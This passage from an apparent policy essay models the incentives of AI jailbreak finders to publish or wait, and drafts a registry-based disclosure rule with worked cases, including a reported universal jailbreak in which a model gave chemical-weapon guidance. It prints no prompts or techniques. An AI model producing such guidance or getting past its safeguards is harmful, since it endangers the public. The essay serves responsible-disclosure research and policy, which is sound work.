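An example with invented numbers, in arbitrary units, has C = 10, q = 0.3, p = 0.2, L = 5 and B = 4. Publishing is then worth 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 9 to the researcher and waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 4 = 11, so the researcher waits.

If a rule copies the patent grace period and protects publication, the developer can't punish the researcher for publishing or refuse the bounty because of it. Publishing is then worth 10 + 4 = 14 to the researcher, while waiting is still worth 11. So the researcher publishes a working jailbreak, which without the rule they would have kept quiet while the developer fixed it.

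Suppose instead that the rule protects the private report, so the researcher keeps credit as the first finder even if someone else publishes during the wait. Waiting is then worth 14 to the researcher, and publishing is worth 9.

The direction of these results doesn't depend on the numbers. When the rule protects publication, publishing is worth qC more than waiting, so it is the better choice whenever there is any chance of being scooped. Waiting is worth B + pL more than publishing when the rule protects the private report, and that amount is never negative. Without either rule, the researcher waits only if B + pL is greater than qC, which in this example means q must be below 50%. If the chance that someone else publishes is 1% a day, q is about 45% over 60 days and 60% over 90, so the researcher would accept a 60-day wait but not a 90-day one.

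Some developers never answer, so there is no bounty and B = 0. Others pay the bounty but demand permanent confidentiality, so a researcher who reports never gets public credit. The table gives the payoffs in each situation:

| Situation | No rule | Rule protects publication | Rule protects the private report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer pays and allows publication after the wait | Publish 9, wait 11 | Publish 14, wait 11 | Publish 9, wait 14 |
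| The developer never answers | Publish 9, wait 7 | Publish 10, wait 7 | Publish 9, wait 10 |
| The developer pays but demands permanent confidentiality | Publish 9, wait 4 | Publish 14, wait 4 | Publish 9, wait 4 |

A developer that ignores reports gives researchers a reason to publish at once. Protecting the private report makes waiting slightly better for the researcher, with a value of 10 against 9 for publishing immediately, but only if the researcher can safely publish when the wait is over. A developer that never replied hasn't agreed to that. If it might still sue or close an account, the value of waiting falls to 9, the same as publishing immediately. The rule therefore also has to protect publication after the deadline.

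Protecting the private report achieves nothing if confidentiality is permanent, because the researcher can never make use of having found the weakness first. Ending the confidentiality after a fixed period would by itself raise the value of waiting from 4 to 11. A larger bounty would also work if it were worth more than 9 to the researcher, as OpenAI's $50,000 probably is to many people. Others would rather stay out, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a Hacker News user with relevant interests who wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask".

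The model assumes that a researcher who comes second loses everything, which is probably an exaggeration. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied teams of structural biologists racing to publish the same discovery. The teams that lost were less likely to get into top journals and received 21% fewer citations. If a scooped researcher loses only 21% of the credit, waiting for a silent developer is worth 9.4 instead of 7, so the researcher would wait even without a rule. But a second paper on a protein can still confirm the first, while a second report of a jailbreak that the developer has already blocked may interest nobody. Jailbreak finders who are scooped therefore probably lose between 21% and all of the credit.

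The model's biggest omission is harm to other people. If publishing the jailbreak early led to attacks that did 20 of harm to strangers, protecting publication would make the researcher 3 better off and the strangers 20 worse off. If the weakness is instead that a chatbot gives bad medical advice, waiting to publish causes the harm, and protecting publication could benefit everyone except the developer.

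Researchers also care about more than their own rewards. xAI offered no bounty for jailbreaks, so the model predicts that Barton-Cooper would have published at once. Instead, he waited ten months and still left out the method. The model also treats q as fixed, but if a rule protected publication, other finders would publish sooner, which would make waiting riskier.

### A draft rule

The draft gives finders priority from the date of a private report and lets them publish most of the finding after a deadline. It relies on a registry, an organization independent of the developers that records the dates:

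| Subject | Draft provision |
|---|---|
| Report | The finder sends the developer and the registry the model's name and version, the prompts and answers, and the number of attempts and successes. |
| Date | The finder's priority runs from the day the registry receives a report that lets someone else reproduce the weakness. |
| Public notice | Within a week, the registry publishes the names of the developer and the model, the date of the report and the deadline. It reveals nothing about the method. |
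| Waiting period | The finder waits 60 days, or until the fix if that comes sooner. A developer that is making progress can get 14 more days, but one that doesn't reply gets no extra time. |
| Publication | The finder may then describe the weakness and how the developer responded. Prompts and answers that would help someone cause serious harm stay private. |
| Behavioral flaws | If secrecy would protect nobody, the finder may publish at once and has 30 days to send the report and claim any bounty. |
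| Protection | The developer treats the finder as first, ahead of anyone who reports or publishes later. It doesn't refuse a bounty or credit, close an account or sue because of the testing or the permitted publication. |
| Contracts | After the deadline, a confidentiality agreement can cover only the dangerous details. It can never stop the finder from telling a government or another affected developer. |
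| Exclusions | The rule doesn't protect people who use the weakness to cause harm, take other users' data, demand money for their silence, publish the dangerous details or rely on stolen information. |

The public notice comes from Project Zero's trial. Willis calls it "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers" because it leaves out anything that would help someone find the flaw. He concedes that it may bring unwelcome attention to vendors when only they can fix the problem and no other companies are waiting for their patches. An AI developer that runs its own model is partly in that position, although businesses that build products on the model would benefit from the warning.

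A public notice also makes it easy to see which vendors have missed their deadlines. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed 44 flaws from that year that vendors still had time to fix and six whose deadlines had passed. Five of the six were in Android and Pixel, Google's own products.

A notice about a jailbreak could cause more trouble than one about a phone flaw. After the Fable 5 episode, a developer might fear that officials would react to the notice before anyone had judged how serious the weakness was. Anthropic currently asks finders to keep even a flaw's existence secret until the company agrees to disclosure, which would rule out such notices. If developers refused to accept them, the registry could delay each notice until the deadline, but the public would then have no sign that a developer was ignoring a report.

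The line between what the finder may publish and what stays private comes from Barton-Cooper and Gleave. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) suggests a reason for it by distinguishing published techniques from published prompts when judging how far a jailbreak could spread. Anyone can paste a prompt into a chatbot, but applying a technique may take skill. If the model's answers give attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models, there is no reason to withhold even the prompt.

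Finders and developers will disagree about which details are dangerous, and the registry would have to decide. It would need a deadline for each decision, because a slow registry could delay publication as effectively as a developer who doesn't respond.

A vague article does little to help an inventor under patent law. The registry, however, holds the finder's full report, so the finder can publish one careful paragraph and still prove that they had the whole method in March.

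The 30-day period for claiming a bounty after publishing a behavioral flaw is much shorter than the 12-month grace period for patents. Inventors need months to prepare an application, while *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting one flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more. A short period also means the developer doesn't have to judge how serious a flaw was a year ago. The protection against lawsuits has no end date, because otherwise the developer could wait for it to expire and then sue.

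The rule only prevents a developer from refusing a bounty because the researcher published the weakness. It can't create a bounty where the developer offers none.

### Who could keep the dates?

A developer could keep its own register, as Anthropic does for the flaws it finds in other people's software. Anthropic's register had 7,349 entries on 2 November. Each entry starts as a date and a hash of the finding. Anthropic adds a severity rating after it has notified the software's maintainer, then names the project and the kind of flaw once the disclosure window closes. If Anthropic withdraws an entry, the hash stays visible, so outsiders can see that the entry existed.

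The ledger's weak point is its dates, which Anthropic states come from its own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated or first listed the hash. That may be harmless in a ledger that mainly tracks progress, but such dates wouldn't settle a dispute with a rival over who found a flaw first.

Keeping its own register also makes it easier for a company to miss its own deadlines. Nearly three weeks after the ledger launched, the security firm VulnCheck counted ten findings that Anthropic still had not revealed after its 90-day deadline. Another 168 were due within 30 days. Anthropic has since revealed many more findings, but VulnCheck could identify the overdue ones only because the ledger was public.

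Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a third-party clearinghouse that could do this job and several others. It would accept reports year-round from people whose identity it had checked, and grade the reports against a standard that all the leading developers had helped write. Outside specialists would check whether the model's answers were dangerous. The clearinghouse would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, with a waiting period long enough for a reasonable fix.

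After the waiting period, the clearinghouse would help the finder publish under their own name and would pay them a bounty from a common fund that participating developers had contributed to. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took. Under the draft rule alone, a developer can avoid paying by grading a jailbreak as trivial, and the common fund would help with this problem.

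The proposal doesn't specify what happens when two people submit the same jailbreak. A clearinghouse that receives every report could decide this better than anyone else, and would only need to add a rule on dates.

No such clearinghouse exists yet, but CERT/CC already coordinates disclosure for ordinary software, and a new tool connects it to AI researchers. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts. Only three of the systems allowed anonymous reports. Only two forms, CERT/CC's and Google's, asked whether the finder had already published or was about to, although the people who receive reports said this was critical for deciding what to handle first.

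Their tool, also called FLARE-AI, produces one standard report that a finder can send to many organizations. The report has six required fields, including a timestamp, and up to 30 in all. Optional fields cover the finder's plans for publication, and a report can include a request for a waiting period. One of the tool's first questions is whether the flaw involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the tool rejects the report and directs the finder to the proper authorities, as a registry would also have to do, because possessing the evidence may be a crime.

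According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, experts at CERT/CC review reports from FLARE-AI and, if it seems warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give the flaw a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a software vulnerability, and publish a note about it. A CVE number gives the finder a public reference for the weakness, written by someone other than the developer.

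FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, so its timestamp exists only in a file that the finder downloads and could edit. The useful date is therefore the day CERT/CC or another recipient gets the report. Longpre and colleagues chose this design partly because a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. The registry in the draft rule would carry the same danger, since it would hold some of the most harmful prompts anyone had found. For those prompts, the registry could store only a hash and the date and leave the full report with the finder and the developer, but then it couldn't compare two reports until their finders revealed them.

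Zhu and colleagues wrote that FLARE-AI, at its release in July 2026, was a demo that delivered reports to only a few organizations. China's disclosure regulations might also keep researchers there from using an American registry.

### A universal jailbreak and a silent developer

Suppose the rule had existed when Barton-Cooper wrote to xAI, and he had also sent his report to the registry on 15 October 2025. By 22 October, a public notice would have named xAI and the model. On 14 December, he could have reported publicly that the model had given guidance on building a chemical weapon and that the company had sent only an automated reply. The prompts and the guidance would have stayed private.

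The registry could also have tried to reach the company by other means, much as Anthropic plans to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply. An unanswered email to one address would then be less likely to end the matter.

The rule would have informed the public about eight months sooner than Barton-Cooper and Gleave's essay did. It would have been less good at protecting him. xAI had no bounty to pay, and the rule would have stopped it from closing his account or suing only if it had accepted the rule. A company that doesn't answer its safety email seems unlikely to accept more obligations. The jailbreak might also have kept working after December, with more people aware that it existed.

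### A flaw that users need to know about

If a chatbot encourages people to stop taking their medication, a finder could publish the conversations the day they discover the problem and would then have 30 days to send the developer a full report. This part of the draft is closest to patent law, because publication comes first and the claim comes later. Few developers pay for such reports, so the finder's main benefit would be keeping their account.

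Finders would have some reason to call everything a behavioral flaw, since this would let them publish immediately. FLARE-AI asks reporters whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, and the same test would be reasonable here. Under it, a finder could publish a chatbot's bad medical advice immediately, because someone who wants to hurt a stranger doesn't need it. If a long conversation gets a model to help users harass someone, the finder would have to report the flaw and wait.

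Some findings are useful to both the public and attackers. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice about drug doses to users who seem depressed. Patients and their families need a warning, but the exact conversation might also show a poisoner what to ask. The finder could publish the warning at once and leave out the doses.

### A model with open weights

For an open-weight model, the waiting period mainly gives companies that offer the model online 60 days to add protections. An account ban would do little harm to the finder, who can test the model on their own computer, so the rule would mainly protect the finder's credit for the discovery.

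The draft would keep dangerous prompts private even though no complete fix will ever come. This may be too strict. If retraining the model already lets people do everything a prompt would, the finder could publish the prompt.

The finder should first check whether the same prompt works on closed models. Longpre and Appel warn that publishing before a fix is riskier when a flaw transfers between models. A prompt that makes an open model no more dangerous could still get past the safeguards of a closed model whose developer doesn't know about it. The waiting period should therefore continue until those developers have had their 60 days. Few finders could test every model on the market, which is a good reason to involve CERT/CC or a clearinghouse.

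### Two finders

Suppose Alice reports a jailbreak to the developer and the registry on 1 March. Bob, who found it independently, posts the full prompt on 1 April. Under American patent law, Alice's private report would give her no priority over Bob's publication. Under the draft rule, Alice counts as first and gets any bounty. She can also publish at once, because Bob has already made the prompt public. Bob gets no protection, since he neither reported the jailbreak nor left out the dangerous details.

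If Bob had reported the weakness on 1 April instead, he would have learned from the notice that someone had reported a weakness in the same model in March, but not whether it was the same weakness. The registry could compare the two reports and let Bob publish on 30 April, when Alice's waiting period ends, rather than making him wait until 31 May, when Alice could already have revealed the weakness. The developer would owe the bounty to Alice, but it could also pay Bob for a variant that needs a different fix.

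The registry can't make other researchers credit Alice. Most people would have seen the jailbreak in Bob's post, and they may keep calling it his. PLOS avoids choosing between researchers by letting its journals consider both papers as new. Alice and Bob would both benefit if more AI conferences did this.

The draft counts the date only from a report that someone else can reproduce. If a vague report were enough, Alice could file dozens of guesses and claim whatever jailbreak Bob later discovered.

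### Objections to the draft

A rule that rewards whoever reports first may encourage people to hurry, as competition does in other fields. Hill and Stein found in *Race to the Bottom* that the most promising projects in structural biology attract the most competitors and are also the most rushed and the lowest in quality.

Under the draft, though, finders would hurry to send a private report, and would then have 60 days to check their work before publishing. The developer would also learn of the weakness sooner. But the people who read the reports would have more work. Open-source projects are already struggling with the number of flaws that people find with AI tools, and a race for priority could similarly overwhelm AI developers with half-tested jailbreaks. Requiring finders to state how often the jailbreak worked would discourage some of these reports, but not all.

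The draft could also help attackers, since even a general description reveals something about the weakness. How much this matters depends on what finders would otherwise have done. The public is safer if someone who would have posted the full prompt on X reports it privately instead, but may be slightly less safe, though better informed, if someone who would have kept quiet publishes a description. Nobody knows how many finders there are of each kind.

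Others would object that 60 days of secrecy is too long now that many finders use the same AI tools. In April, an open-source contributor wrote on a mailing list run by Openwall (2026) that the volume of reports was causing accidental leaks. The contributor suggested publishing some reports on arrival so that more developers could help with the fixes, particularly when other people were probably finding the same flaws with the same AI service. Greg (2026), another participant, had argued the day before that giving up secrecy doesn't speed up fixes but forces teams to drop other work, so they should do it only in real emergencies.

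The argument for making reports public early is weak for a closed AI model. Volunteers can write a patch for an open-source program, but they can't retrain Anthropic's classifiers. The argument is stronger for an open-weight model, because outsiders can build protections and share them with the companies that offer the model online.

A more serious problem is that the rule binds only developers who accept it, and a researcher who needs access to several models has to follow the strictest policy among them.

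Without a developer's consent, the registry could still record dates, publish notices and list missed deadlines, as Project Zero does for vendors that never asked it to. Finders could cite those dates when claiming credit. But a developer might accept limits on how it handles bounties, accounts and lawsuits only under pressure. Transluce's threat to withhold advance notice applies some pressure, but carrying it out also delays the fix, which may leave users at risk for longer. A legislature could impose the rule instead, as the EU did for whistleblowers, whose protection no contract can waive.

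A safe harbor with a deadline, like the one Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues drafted in 2024, would give researchers much of the same protection more simply, because it needs no registry and no rule about who was first.

In the model, such a safe harbor is enough to make waiting the better choice if the developer pays a bounty. The researcher's payoff is then 11 for waiting and 9 for publishing at once. Protecting the report's priority raises the 11 to 14, but it changes the choice only if there is no bounty or someone else is quite likely to publish first. Without a bounty, the payoff for waiting is only 7 under the safe harbor alone, and priority protection raises it to 10. These conditions may well be typical, because most developers don't pay for jailbreaks and AI tools are probably making rediscovery more common. But if jailbreak finders lose as little by coming second as structural biologists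 do, the payoff for waiting without a bounty would be 9.4 under the safe harbor alone. That is already more than the payoff for publishing at once, and priority protection would add only 0.6.
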